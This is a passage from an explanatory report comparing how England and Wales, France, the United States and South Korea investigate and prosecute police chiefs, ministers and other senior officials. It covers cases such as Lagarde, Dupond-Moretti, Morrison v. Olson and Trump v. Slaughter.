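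The rule for complaints is almost as strict. The local policing body must refer a complaint about a head of force to the IOPC unless it is satisfied, from the complaint alone, that the conduct would not justify criminal or disciplinary proceedings even if proved. It cannot make preliminary inquiries first, so it has little chance to dispose of an awkward allegation quietly. If the IOPC then finds an indication of a crime or of conduct that would justify disciplinary proceedings, it must again choose a directed or independent investigation.

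The IOPC can also demand a case that a force has kept, or take up a matter that no one has referred. Tewari wants Parliament to give the Lokpal this kind of initiative. But the IOPC still has to learn of a matter before it can act. In July 2026, responding to a report on police leadership, Watson said that when the IOPC investigates senior leaders, it too often uncovers long-standing concerns that nobody had reported. She called for better protection for whistleblowers and more independent oversight of senior appointments.

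An elected police and crime commissioner can appoint and dismiss the chief constable, so the chief constable would be a poor choice to investigate the commissioner. The IOPC's *Investigations* lists commissioners, their deputies and the London Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime as within the IOPC's remit. Under separate regulations from 2012, the IOPC deals only with possible crimes by these officials. Other complaints go to a local panel made up mostly of councillors, or in London to the capital's own authorities.

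### The assessment of Boris Johnson

The IOPC assessed Boris Johnson's conduct while he was prime minister because he had been mayor of London, and the mayor does the work of a police and crime commissioner. In September 2019 an official at the Greater London Authority, the mayor's administration, referred his conduct as mayor between 2008 and 2016 to the IOPC. The allegation was that Jennifer Arcuri, a technology entrepreneur, had received sponsorship money and places on trade missions because of a friendship with Johnson. Johnson denied any wrongdoing.

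The IOPC spent about eight months on a preliminary inquiry into whether there were reasonable grounds to suspect misconduct in public office, the crime of seriously abusing an official position. In May 2020 it announced that it would not open a criminal investigation. It had found no evidence that Johnson influenced the payments or secured Arcuri's places, but it had found evidence that the officials who made those decisions believed the two were close and that this belief affected their decisions. It also said that Johnson might have breached the authority's code of conduct by failing to declare an interest.

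The possible breach of the code was a matter for the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor. The IOPC had therefore answered only the criminal question, and it never had to choose between using its own investigators and directing police. The case still shows that an outside body can examine a head of government without that person's consent. But the IOPC had jurisdiction only because of Johnson's former job as mayor. It would have had no role if a minister had faced the same allegation about a government department's money.

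### Caseload and delay

Most referrals go back to the police. According to Fairfield, the IOPC independently investigated one in six referrals in 2018/19, and expected to investigate one in 28 in 2023/24 and one in 32 by 2025/26. The share in 2025/26 was higher than expected, at about one in 22. The IOPC (2026) reported a record 7,088 referrals that year and 316 new independent investigations, up from 241 the year before.

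These headline figures cover independent investigations, so they do not show how often the IOPC uses the directed mode. Its announcements give some idea of the cases it directs. In spring 2026 it reported three court cases that followed directed investigations. A West Yorkshire officer pleaded guilty to perverting the course of justice over her own speeding offences, prosecutors had charged a former Metropolitan Police officer with fraud and corruption offences, and two Derbyshire call handlers faced charges over alleged leaks to criminals. All three cases involve dishonesty or corruption, and the announcements do not describe any of the suspects as senior. Police forces already have anti-corruption teams for this kind of work, which may be why the IOPC prefers to direct such investigations, though three cases are too few to be sure.

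Independent investigations have become slower. Fairfield found that they took nine months on average and that 15% took more than a year. In 2024/25 the IOPC finished 71.7% of its core investigations, which exclude its largest inquiries, within 12 months, against a target of 85%. The IOPC (2026) reported 73% for 2025/26 and set a target of 75% for the following year.

The IOPC's *Summary of outcomes* for 2023/24 covers 305 completed independent investigations, of which 170 concerned the conduct of 377 officers and staff. The IOPC found that 186 of these people, about half, had a case to answer for misconduct or gross misconduct, and referred 69 to prosecutors. A case to answer means only that, in the IOPC's judgment, a disciplinary panel could find against the person.

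Fairfield made 93 recommendations. Several aimed to reduce delay, for example through narrower terms of reference and specialist teams for deaths caused by police use of force. Another concerned conduct matters that the IOPC sends back to forces. If there is no complainant to ask for a review, the IOPC never learns how the force handled the case, so it cannot tell whether its staff were right to send it back, and nobody outside the force catches a bad investigation. Fairfield suggested legislating to fix this if necessary. The problem mostly doesn't arise for heads of forces, because the IOPC cannot send a conduct matter about them back for a local investigation.

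### Who should chair misconduct hearings?

The IOPC can order a force to hold a misconduct hearing, but a separate panel decides whether the officer is guilty and whether to dismiss them. Until 2016 a senior police officer chaired the panel. Independent lawyers, known as legally qualified chairs, then took over in cases of gross misconduct, meaning misconduct serious enough to justify dismissal. In 2024 the government made chief officers the chairs again, and they now sit with two lay members.

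Supporters of the 2024 change argued that chief constables answer for standards in their force and so need the power to remove bad officers. They also thought panels led by lawyers were too reluctant to dismiss people. But Nick Hawkins, a barrister who chaired hearings in around 20 force areas, says panels dismissed officers in the overwhelming majority of cases where they found gross misconduct, and that when they did not, it was often because a senior officer had given a character reference. This is one chair's experience, and Hawkins lost the role because of the change.

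Hawkins has a stronger argument about fairness. In *Findlay v. United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights found that an army court martial breached the right to a fair trial. One senior officer had convened the court and appointed its members and the prosecutor. Hawkins sees the same defect in the new police hearings. The chief constable controls the investigation and the decision to bring charges, and is the line manager of the chair, who is normally an assistant chief constable. Hawkins knew of no legal challenge but thought one would have a reasonable chance.

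The argument is weaker when the IOPC has directed the investigation and ordered the hearing, because the chief constable then controls neither. The chair still works for the chief constable, though, which could harm an officer the chief wants to dismiss or help one the chief wants to keep.

Scotland has its own system. Paterson (2026) reported in *Alarm over ‘two-tier’ police misconduct hearings* that the Scottish government had put regulations before parliament that would require an independent member on panels hearing gross misconduct cases against senior officers, but not on panels for lower ranks. An earlier review by Elish Angiolini, a former head of Scotland's prosecution service, had recommended an independent legally qualified chair for every rank. The Scottish Police Federation, which represents officers, asked why people who face the same penalty should have different access to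 independent judgment. Justice Secretary Neil Gray replied that senior officers' leadership role and public visibility justify extra scrutiny. In early November 2026 a parliamentary committee was still gathering evidence on the regulations.

Gray's argument is a reason to give senior officers an independent panel member, but not a reason to deny one to constables. Independence may matter more in senior cases, since it is hard to find anyone in a force without a professional tie to its leaders. But a constable may also face a panel whose chair answers to the person who wants the constable dismissed.

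The police accountability system in England and Wales is under review again. On 30 July 2026 the government appointed Jason Beer, a barrister, and Lynne Owens, a former deputy head of the Metropolitan Police, to examine it from start to finish. Owens's police career would bar her from running the IOPC. The Home Office's *Police misconduct processes to be reviewed* gives delay as a main reason for the review, because victims can wait years for an answer and innocent officers can spend years away from front-line work. The findings are due within six months, according to 5 Essex Chambers' *Jason Beer KC appointed by Government to conduct end-to-end review* (2026). The Police Federation's *Federation seeks key role in police accountability review* (2026) calls for rank-and-file officers to have a central part in it.

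### Ministers and the Mandelson case

Three bodies share the work of investigating ministers, for whom there is no equivalent of the IOPC. The case of Peter Mandelson shows how they divide it. Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, was ambassador to the United States until the government dismissed him in September 2025 over his association with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In February 2026 the Metropolitan Police began a criminal investigation into an allegation that he had passed government information to Epstein years earlier, when he was business secretary. He denies acting criminally.

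The police deal with possible crimes. In March 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Ministers order overhaul of Whitehall standards regime to tighten appointment and vetting* described the specifics of the case as a matter for the police.

The Independent Adviser investigates whether ministers have broken their code of conduct, the Ministerial Code. The Adviser used to need the prime minister's permission to open an investigation but can now start one without it. The prime minister still decides whether a minister who broke the code should stay in office. The Adviser had no obvious part in the Mandelson case, because ambassadors are not ministers and Mandelson had left ministerial office in 2010.

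The Ethics and Integrity Commission, which the government set up in October 2025, works on rules and does not investigate individuals. After the Mandelson case, the prime minister asked it to review how ministers and senior officials disclose their finances, how transparent lobbying is, and which jobs people may take after leaving government. The government also ordered a review of security vetting and asked a House of Lords committee to consider how the house could remove members who bring it into disrepute.

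None of these bodies can direct the police. If detectives decided to drop a case against a minister, the Adviser could consider only whether the minister had broken the Ministerial Code, and the Commission could only recommend better rules. The IOPC could investigate whether the detectives had behaved improperly, but could not take over their investigation of the minister.

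## France: judges who decide whether prosecutors must pursue a minister

In France, unlike in Britain, a commission of judges from three of the country's highest courts decides whether a criminal complaint against a minister goes ahead. The commission is part of the Court of Justice of the Republic (Cour de justice de la République, or CJR), which tries ministers for crimes committed in office.

France created the CJR in July 1993, after a scandal over blood products contaminated with HIV. Until then, ministers were tried by an older High Court of Justice. Only parliament could send them there, and victims could not complain to the court. According to a 1993 report of the Sénat, the upper house, the reform gave victims that right but added a screening step so that complaints would not undermine ministerial office.

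The CJR covers only what ministers do in carrying out their duties. Ordinary courts handle the rest, so they tried Jérôme Cahuzac, a budget minister who hid money abroad, and convicted him of tax fraud. The CJR does not cover presidents, and Article 67, as published in the Assemblée nationale's *Constitution*, bars anyone from investigating or prosecuting a sitting president.

### Two commissions and a court

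The constitution sets the membership of the trial court. The Sénat's *Projet de loi organique sur la Cour de justice de la République* (1993) describes the make-up of the two commissions. This bill became the organic law, a type of statute that fills in the constitution's details. Most of the judges come from the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases.

| Part | Members | Who chooses them |
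|---|---|---|
| Petitions commission | Three Cour de cassation judges, two members of the top administrative court and two of the national audit court | Their own institutions, for five years |
| Investigating commission | Three Cour de cassation judges, with three substitutes | The senior judges of that court, for three years |
| Trial court | Six members of each house of parliament and three Cour de cassation judges, one of whom presides | Each house, and the senior judges of the Cour de cassation |

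No minister helps choose the members of either commission, whereas India's prime minister sits on the committee that selects the Lokpal. The government has more influence over the prosecutor general at the Cour de cassation, who brings cases before the CJR. The head of state appoints the prosecutor general, and the council that oversees judicial careers gives only a non-binding opinion, but the council itself proposes the candidates for judges of the Cour de cassation.

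### The route of a complaint

Anyone who claims that a minister's crime harmed them can complain to the petitions commission. The complaint must name the minister, set out the alleged facts and be signed. If it does not give enough information, the commission can order a preliminary inquiry, in which one of its judges uses powers that a prosecutor normally has. The commission then either closes the case or sends it to the prosecutor general, and nobody can appeal the decision. The 1993 bill required the commission to tell complainants the outcome but did not require it to give reasons.

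The prosecutor general has to act once the commission transmits a case. Under the constitution, the commission sends the case "for the purpose of" bringing it before the CJR, and the bill required it to state the crimes for which there were grounds to prosecute. The prosecutor general then issues a formal request that opens the investigation. The constitution has no rule on what happens if the prosecutor general refuses. In the case of Éric Dupond-Moretti, a justice minister, the defence argued that the prosecutor general had no choice at this stage. According to the Cour de cassation's *Assemblée plénière — 28 juillet 2023* (2023), the judges did not have to settle the point because the prosecutor general had also asked to pursue the minister.

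The prosecutor general can propose a case without a complaint, but can start it only if the petitions commission agrees. Before asking the commission, the prosecutor general may make brief checks, such as obtaining copies of existing papers from another prosecutor's office. The commission can also order a case that the prosecutor general does not want to pursue.

The three judges of the investigating commission then run the inquiry themselves, whereas the Lokpal directs the CBI from outside. The judges question ministers in person and can have gendarmes help with searches, but they may investigate only what the petitions commission has approved. In a case about the government's handling of Covid-19, the investigating judges treated the nature of a pandemic as a reason to look more widely. According to the Cour de cassation's *Rapport annuel 2023* (2024), they could act only within the limits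 set by the petitions commission's decisions. If the judges find evidence of a separate crime, they need that commission's agreement to pursue it. This protects ministers from an open-ended search for something to charge them with, but it also means that the first reading of a complaint can limit the whole investigation.

When the investigation ends, the prosecutor general recommends dropping the case or holding a trial, and the investigating judges decide. At the trial, the fifteen members vote by secret ballot, and a conviction needs an absolute majority of eight votes. The twelve parliamentarians can therefore convict or acquit even if all three professional judges disagree.

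### Eleven ministers in thirty years

The petitions commission stops most complaints. It received 25 between January 2012 and the parliamentary budget report that autumn, and thousands during the pandemic. But according to Le Club des juristes, a legal think tank, only ten ministers had faced accusations before the court when Dupond-Moretti's trial opened on 6 November 2023.

| Year | Minister and subject | Outcome |
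|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Laurent Fabius, Georgina Dufoix and Edmond Hervé: contaminated blood | Fabius and Dufoix acquitted; Hervé convicted, no penalty |
| 2000 | Ségolène Royal: defamation | Acquitted |
| 2004 | Michel Gillibert: fraud | Three years suspended, €20,000 fine |
| 2010 | Charles Pasqua: three corruption cases | One year suspended in one case, acquitted in two |
| 2016 | Christine Lagarde: negligence | Convicted, no penalty |
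| 2019 | Jean-Jacques Urvoas: breach of professional secrecy | One month suspended, €5,000 fine |
| 2021 | Édouard Balladur and François Léotard: arms contracts and campaign money | Balladur acquitted; Léotard two years suspended, €100,000 fine |
| 2023 | Éric Dupond-Moretti: conflict of interest | Acquitted |

The court convicted six of the eleven and sent none of them to prison. It is hard to say whether an ordinary court would have been harsher, because the offences ranged from breach of professional secrecy to fraud.

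Some cases get past the petitions commission but never reach trial. In July 2020 the commission forwarded complaints about the pandemic against the prime minister and others, according to the Cour de cassation (2023). In the same ruling, the court annulled the formal accusation against Agnès Buzyn, a former health minister. The investigating commission dropped the whole case in July 2025.

### Christine Lagarde

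When Lagarde was finance minister, the businessman Bernard Tapie was in a long dispute with the state over a formerly state-owned bank's sale of his stake in Adidas. In 2007 she let the dispute go to private arbitration. The arbitrators awarded Tapie about €400 million of public money the following year, and she chose not to challenge the award.

The case began in 2011, when the prosecutor general, Jean-Louis Nadal, asked the petitions commission for permission to pursue her. The commission agreed in August, a few weeks after she became head of the International Monetary Fund. The investigation lasted more than four years. By then a new prosecutor general, Jean-Claude Marin, wanted to drop the case, but the investigating judges sent her to trial anyway. At the trial, Marin asked the court to acquit her.

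In December 2016 the court convicted Lagarde of negligence for failing to contest the award, but cleared her over the decision to go to arbitration. The offence carried up to a year in prison and a €15,000 fine. The court imposed no penalty and kept the conviction off her criminal record, citing her international reputation and the financial crisis she had been dealing with. The IMF's board declared its confidence in her the same day.

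If the prosecutor had had the final say, the case would have ended in 2015. The conviction is also some evidence against the claim that parliamentarians protect ministers, since a court made up mostly of parliamentarians found her guilty against the advice of a career prosecutor. However, the court imposed no penalty, which supports the claim.

Lagarde's case was also awkward because the CJR can try only ministers, so ordinary courts tried her former chief of staff, Stéphane Richard, over the same arbitration. They acquitted him in 2019 and convicted him on appeal in 2021, years after her trial. The two sets of judges heard overlapping evidence, and neither could rule on everyone involved.

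### Éric Dupond-Moretti

Dupond-Moretti was a famous defence lawyer before he became justice minister in July 2020. Shortly before his appointment, he had filed a complaint over financial prosecutors who had gone through his phone records to find the source of a leak. He had also publicly attacked the methods of a judge who had investigated one of his clients. During his first months as minister, the ministry opened administrative inquiries into the judge and three of the prosecutors. The question was whether he had used his office in matters where he had a personal interest, which is a crime in France even if the official gains no money. He said he had followed his department's advice.

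Anticor, an anti-corruption association, and two unions of magistrates (in France, both judges and prosecutors) complained about the minister to the petitions commission. The prosecutor general, François Molins, also asked the commission to let him pursue the minister. On 8 January 2021 the commission passed on the complaints and approved Molins's request, and the investigation opened five days later. In July the investigating judges searched the justice ministry with help from gendarmes and members of the commission that protects defence secrets, according to the Cour de cassation's *Rapport du conseiller* (2023). The judges formally accused the minister two weeks later and sent him for trial in October 2022.

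Dupond-Moretti contested almost every step of the investigation but did not stop it, whereas court challenges have stalled the Lokpal's most prominent cases. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, rejected his challenge to the rules on searching a ministry in its *Décision n° 2023-1046 QPC du 21 avril 2023* (2023). The head of the Cour de cassation repeatedly declined to hear his appeals immediately, and the court ruled on eight of them together in July 2023. It annulled the seizure of some papers because a clerk had sorted them during the search, a task reserved for a judge, but the remaining evidence was enough for the trial to go ahead.

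One of his objections concerned Molins, who had co-written a newspaper article criticising the inquiry into the financial prosecutors. The defence said Molins had also advised ministry staff on whether to open that inquiry, and it wanted him to testify. The Cour de cassation answered that a prosecutor's alleged bias could not invalidate the case, because a prosecutor does not decide whether a charge is well founded. This is easier to accept because the petitions commission had to approve Molins's request and other judges then examined the evidence. Still, the minister had some reason to complain about facing a prosecutor who had played a part in the underlying events.

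His position was also odd because French prosecutors work under the authority of the justice ministry. In the Union syndicale des magistrats' *Rejet des pourvois de M. Dupond-Moretti contre son renvoi* (2023), magistrates' organisations called the prospect of trying a serving justice minister unprecedented. Dupond-Moretti stayed in office throughout the trial. Molins had retired by then, and his successor, Rémy Heitz, asked for a one-year suspended sentence.

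The court acquitted him on 29 November 2023. It found that he had a conflict of interest, but that the prosecution had not proved he knowingly committed the crime. In parliament, the opposition deputy Ugo Bernalicis attacked the verdict, which some of his fellow deputies had helped reach, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Relaxe du garde des sceaux par la Cour de justice*.

### Keeping the filter and replacing the court

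Bernalicis objected to the trial court, and many critics of the CJR would keep the petitions commission. Bayou, Iordanoff and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Proposition de loi constitutionnelle visant à supprimer la Cour de Justice* that professional judges at the Paris court of appeal try ministers instead. They did so without accusing the parliamentarians of dishonesty. They argued that the public will see any verdict as political, because a conviction looks like the opposition's revenge for losing an election and an acquittal looks like politicians protecting one another. The Journal officiel's *Composition de la Cour de justice de la République* (2020) lists one of the bill's signatories, Charles de Courson, among the court's parliamentary members.

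The case for a filter is that almost every day ministers make decisions that hurt somebody. In ordinary French procedure, someone who claims to be the victim of a crime can often force a judge to open an investigation by joining the case as a civil party. If that applied to ministers, their opponents could easily keep them under investigation. The CJR does not admit civil parties, and the petitions commission can stop a complaint before anyone searches a ministry. Bayou and colleagues accept this argument. Their bill has a petitions commission with the same seven seats, and even prosecutors and investigating judges would have to go through it. The bill would also hold ministers liable for a failure to act only if the choice was directly and personally theirs.

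Giving parliamentarians twelve of the fifteen seats is harder to defend. The lawmakers of 1993 cited the separation of powers, as they did not want judges alone to try members of the government. Dupond-Moretti's case lends this concern some support. Magistrates complained about him, investigated him and prosecuted him over his treatment of other magistrates, so a conviction by a court made up entirely of magistrates would have looked like retaliation. But that is a reason to include some outsiders, and parliamentarians are a poor choice when the defendant leads or opposes their party. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can check whether members voted along party lines.

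Attempts to abolish the court go back more than a decade. A committee of the Assemblée nationale examined a bill by the Green deputy Noël Mamère in the 2011–12 session, and President François Hollande's government introduced another in 2013. Emmanuel Macron promised abolition in 2017. His government included it in a constitutional bill in May 2018 but withdrew the bill the following year. A national consultation on the justice system then recommended trying ministers under ordinary rules, again with a filter. The 2023 bill lapsed when Macron dissolved the Assemblée nationale in June 2024.

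Abolishing the CJR requires a constitutional amendment. Both houses must pass the same text, which must then be approved by voters in a referendum or by three-fifths of parliament in a joint session. None of the proposals has got that far, and the CJR still exists in 2026.

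## The United States and South Korea: separate prosecutors for the highest officials

A directing body depends on investigators who work for someone else. The United States and South Korea have tried giving cases against the highest officials to a separate prosecutor with their own staff and the power to bring at least some charges. From 1978 to 1999, American judges appointed an independent counsel for each new case. South Korea has had a permanent office since 2021.

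The American law, the Ethics in Government Act of 1978, was a response to the Watergate scandal. In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the Justice Department to dismiss Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and the deputy attorney general resigned rather than obey, but the next official in line dismissed Cox. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) describes the act as an attempt to restrain the executive branch after the misdeeds of Nixon's administration.

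### From allegation to independent counsel

The law covered the president, the vice president, cabinet members, other top officials in the White House, the Justice Department and the CIA, and some people who worked on the president's campaign. The attorney general could also use it for anyone else whose investigation might create a conflict of interest. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Morrison v. Olson* (1988) describes how the procedure worked by the late 1980s.

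The process began when the attorney general received enough information to justify investigating whether one of these people had committed a federal crime, other than a minor one. The attorney general then had 90 days for a preliminary inquiry, but could not use subpoenas, plea bargains, offers of immunity or a grand jury (a panel of citizens that can demand evidence and approve charges). The attorney general had to request an independent counsel unless there were "no reasonable grounds to believe that further investigation is warranted", and also had to request one if the 90 days ran out without a decision.

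The attorney general's request went to a panel of three federal judges, whom the Chief Justice appointed for two-year terms. The panel chose the counsel and set the scope of the case. Unlike France's petitions commission, it could not act without such a request. No court could overturn an attorney general's refusal to make one. Members of certain congressional committees could ask the attorney general to seek a counsel, but they were entitled only to a reply.

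An independent counsel had nearly all the powers of the Justice Department, which had to suspend its own work on the matter and pay the counsel's costs. Counsels hired their own staff and decided whether to prosecute, but they had to follow the department's policies where possible. Only the attorney general could dismiss a counsel, and only for good cause or incapacity. The attorney general then had to explain the dismissal to the judges and Congress, and the counsel could ask a federal court for reinstatement.

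The law set no deadline. A counsel's job ended when the counsel declared the work finished, or when the panel of judges found that it was substantially complete. The judges had no power to supervise the investigation, although they sometimes tried. They reportedly once told a counsel to postpone part of an inquiry, and the Supreme Court warned that the law did not authorise such orders.

### *Morrison v. Olson*

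In 1982 Theodore Olson, a senior Justice Department lawyer, advised President Ronald Reagan during a dispute with Congress over documents about the clean-up of toxic waste. In a 3,000-page report published in 1985, a committee of the House of Representatives suggested that Olson had given Congress false testimony about the affair, and that two other officials, one of whom had been deputy attorney general, had wrongly withheld documents.

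The Justice Department's Public Integrity Section, which handles corruption cases, recommended an independent counsel for all three. The attorney general requested one only for Olson. Alexia Morrison, who became the counsel in May 1986, later asked for the other two cases. The attorney general refused, and the panel held that it could not overrule him, but it let her examine whether Olson had conspired with the other two. All three officials defied her subpoenas, arguing that the law was unconstitutional.

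The Supreme Court upheld the law by seven votes to one. Under the US Constitution, the president appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent, but Congress can let courts or heads of departments appoint "inferior" officers. Chief Justice William Rehnquist's majority opinion held that Morrison was an inferior officer because the attorney general could remove her, her duties were narrow, and her job would end with her one case. The opinion also held that it made sense for judges to choose her, because the executive branch has a conflict of interest when it investigates its own leaders.

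The rule on dismissal was harder to justify. Rehnquist accepted that prosecution is executive work, and earlier cases had suggested that the president must be free to dismiss anyone who does purely executive work. He replaced that test with one under which a limit on dismissal is unconstitutional if it prevents the president from carrying out his constitutional duties. He thought this limit did not, because the attorney general could still dismiss a counsel for misconduct. The attorney general also decided whether to request a counsel and supplied the facts that determined the scope of the case.

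Justice Antonin Scalia, the only dissenter, thought the case was simple because the Constitution gives the executive power to the president, prosecution is part of that power, and the law took control of some prosecutions away from the president. He also thought the attorney general's control over requests was largely theoretical, because after a 3,000-page accusation from Congress and a 90-day inquiry without subpoenas, few attorneys general could risk announcing that there was nothing to investigate.

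Scalia's other objection was that using an independent counsel was unfair to the suspect. An ordinary prosecutor has too many cases and has to drop the trivial ones, whereas an independent counsel had a single suspect and "nothing else to do but to investigate you". Scalia quoted Robert Jackson, a former attorney general, who had warned that a prosecutor could pick a person and then search the law books for an offence. Voters can blame the president if ordinary prosecutors do this, but they could not punish anyone if an independent counsel did it, because the judges who chose the counsel had their jobs for life.

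This argument is strong on how independent counsels might behave, but it relies too much on voters. A president who quietly ends an investigation of a friend suffers politically only if the public finds out, and a president in a second term does not face another election. Watergate had shown that a president under investigation could have the prosecutor fired.

In Olson's own case, Morrison found insufficient evidence to charge him. The investigation had lasted almost three years.

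### Twenty investigations

The Congressional Research Service's *Independent Counsels Appointed Under the Ethics in Government Act of 1978* counts 20 investigations under the law, which had cost about $229 million by September 2005. Nobody faced charges in 12 of them. Only two of the principal suspects had lasting convictions. Michael Deaver, a former Reagan aide, was convicted of perjury, and Henry Cisneros, a housing secretary under President Bill Clinton, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and later received a presidential pardon.

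These are some of the early cases:

| Main subject | Dates | Cost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton Jordan, White House chief of staff: alleged cocaine use | November 1979 to May 1980 | $182,000 | No charge |
| Tim Kraft, presidential campaign manager: alleged cocaine use | September 1980 to January 1982 | $3,300 | No charge |
| Theodore Olson: testimony to Congress | April 1986 to March 1989 | $2.1 million | No charge |
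| Michael Deaver: lobbying after leaving office | May 1986 to August 1989 | $1.6 million | Convicted of perjury |
| Oliver North and others: secret arms sales to Iran | December 1986 to August 1993 | $47.9 million | Many convictions, but several collapsed on appeal or ended in pardons |
| Lyn Nofziger, former White House aide, and Edwin Meese, attorney general: lobbying and conflicts of interest | February 1987 to July 1988 | $2.8 million | Nofziger's conviction overturned; no charge against Meese |

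The law made a low conviction rate likely, so two convictions in 20 cases do not necessarily mean that it failed. The attorney general had to request a counsel whenever further investigation was warranted, a much lower standard than the one for bringing charges. Some counsels cleared their suspects quickly and cheaply, which is useful to an innocent official. The count also includes only the principal suspect in each case. Samuel Pierce, Reagan's housing secretary, was not charged, partly because of his age and health, but the counsels who investigated his department won convictions against several of its officials and a former treasurer of the United States.

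The most expensive investigation in the table concerned the Iran-Contra affair, in which officials secretly sold arms to Iran and allegedly diverted the profits to rebels in Nicaragua. Congress gave immunity to two of the main suspects, Oliver North and John Poindexter of Reagan's national security staff, in return for public testimony. An appeals court later threw out all five of Poindexter's convictions because this compelled testimony had tainted the case. It also overturned one of North's three convictions, and the counsel dropped the other two after the court ordered a check for the same problem. An independent counsel could prosecute without the president's permission, but the president could still issue pardons. In December 1992, President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in the affair, including Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary who was awaiting trial.

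Independent counsels could also harm officials without a trial. James McKay wrote in his final report that Meese had "probably violated the criminal law" in some instances but that no prosecution was warranted, so Meese had no trial at which to contest the finding.

### Why both parties let the law lapse

The law expired every five years unless Congress renewed it. Republicans disliked it after Iran-Contra, and Congress let it lapse at the end of 1992 and revived it in 1994. By then Attorney General Janet Reno had appointed Robert Fiske to investigate Whitewater, a failed property investment by Bill and Hillary Clinton. The judges replaced him with Kenneth Starr because a prosecutor chosen by Clinton's attorney general would not look independent. Democrats thought Starr did not look independent either, because he had served in a Republican administration.

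Starr's investigation expanded from property to whether Clinton had lied under oath about a sexual relationship with Monica Lewinsky, a White House intern. Reno requested the expansion and the judges approved it, as the law required. Starr's report led the House of Representatives to impeach Clinton in December 1998, and the Senate acquitted him two months later.

Each party had now watched an independent counsel pursue its own president's administration for years. Reno and Starr both advised Congress against renewing the law, and it expired on 30 June 1999. Counsels already at work could continue, and the one investigating Cisneros did so until 2006, more than six years after Cisneros pleaded guilty. Scalia had predicted something similar. The judges could end that investigation once it was substantially complete, and had to monitor its progress to decide whether to do so, but they let it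 continue.

### Special counsels

Since 1999, the attorney general has appointed special counsels under Justice Department regulations. The attorney general chooses someone from outside the government, defines the case, and can block a step that is clearly out of line with the department's practices, but must report any such block to Congress when the investigation ends. As before, the attorney general can dismiss the prosecutor only for misconduct, incapacity or another good cause. Unlike the earlier protections, these are in the department's own rules, which a later attorney general can repeal.

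The rules for starting a case changed less. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Special Counsels, Independent Counsels, and Special Prosecutors* (2017), only the attorney general can begin an appointment under either system. But the old law required the attorney general to request an appointment when the evidence met its standard, whereas the regulations leave more to the attorney general's judgment.

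Under the newer system, for example, Attorney General Merrick Garland appointed Jack Smith in November 2022 to lead two investigations of Donald Trump, who had just announced that he would run for president again. One concerned Trump's efforts to stay in power after the 2020 election, and the other concerned classified documents at his Florida estate. According to AP's *Garland names special counsel to lead Trump-related probes*, Garland kept ultimate oversight but stressed that Smith would make his own decisions. Smith charged Trump in both cases, and Trump pleaded not guilty.

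In July 2024, Judge Aileen Cannon dismissed the documents case. She held in *United States v. Trump* (available on FindLaw) that Smith's appointment violated the constitutional rules on appointing officers and that his funding was unlawful. Earlier courts had ruled the other way. According to the legal forum Just Security, the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld the appointment of Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election. Cannon instead agreed with Justice Clarence Thomas, who had expressed doubts about Smith's appointment in a separate case about Trump's immunity.

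According to another analysis in Just Security, the Constitution clearly lets Congress authorise an attorney general to appoint an officer like Smith, and the question is whether any existing statute does so for a person from outside the department. If that is right, Congress could remove the doubt by passing a short law. No higher court settled the matter, because the Justice Department dropped its appeal. In February 2026 Cannon relied on the same view of Smith's appointment when she blocked the release of his report on the case, according to The Washington Times (2026).

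Trump never went on trial in either case. Prosecutors closed both after he won the 2024 election, because the department does not prosecute a sitting president. The department is now investigating Smith's handling of the documents case, according to CBS News' *Top federal prosecutor in L.A. tapped for DOJ probes into Mar-a-Lago raid*. The investigation is part of a wider inquiry into an alleged conspiracy against Trump by former officials. The Straits Times' *Trump ally Essayli to lead stalled probe into Trump documents case* reported in November 2026 that the wider inquiry had stalled after several senior prosecutors left, and had not produced charges alleging such a conspiracy. Even so, anyone considering the job of special counsel now knows that a suspect who wins office can have the counsel investigated, and rules against dismissal do not protect a counsel who has left the job.

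### The president's power to dismiss

Congress would find it harder to bring back the independent counsel today. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. A statute let him dismiss her only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the statute was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the commissioners exercise the president's power, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will.

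The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect the heads of independent agencies. *Morrison* had relied partly on that decision. *Reason* had expected the court to draw on Scalia's dissent in *Morrison*. Roberts quoted both the dissent and the majority opinion in that case to show that the 1935 reasoning had already collapsed. But he did not overrule *Morrison*, which he described as a decision about inferior officers, whose position was not before the court.

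The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) therefore treats the protection of inferior officers as an open question. The Regulatory Review's *The Fate of Independent Adjudication and the Civil Service?* (2026) suggests that officers such as the judges who hear cases inside agencies could keep their protection because they work under superiors whom the president can dismiss. This would not help an independent counsel much, since Congress created the job to avoid that kind of supervision. Scalia made the same distinction in 1988, when he accepted limits on dismissing officers who had a real superior but argued that Morrison did not have one.

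On the same day as *Slaughter*, the court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal because of the central bank's unusual history. That exception is unlikely to cover prosecutors chosen by judges under a standing law, who date only from 1978. If Congress enacted the old limits on dismissal again, the court would probably strike them down, and the same reasoning would threaten a federal body with power to prosecute AI companies. The court would be more likely to allow a body that only gathers information, which could expose wrongdoing but not take anyone to court. Roberts repeated an older ruling that investigative and informative powers can count as an aid to Congress rather than a use of executive power.

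### South Korea's permanent office

South Korea's Corruption Investigation Office for High-ranking Officials, or CIO, opened in January 2021. Korean prosecutors had long controlled both major investigations and the decision to charge, so corrupt prosecutors faced little threat except from their colleagues. The CIO was meant to end this as a permanent office. A seven-member committee, including nominees of the governing party and the opposition, proposes two candidates for chief, and the president chooses one to serve a single three-year term.

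The CIO can investigate the president, ministers, members of the National Assembly, judges, prosecutors, generals and other senior officials. Chang Se-jeong, an editorial writer at the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, writes that it covers all 3,584 judges, all 2,292 prosecutors and about 2,700 civil servants in the top grades, but only about 80 of the country's 144,000 or so police officers.

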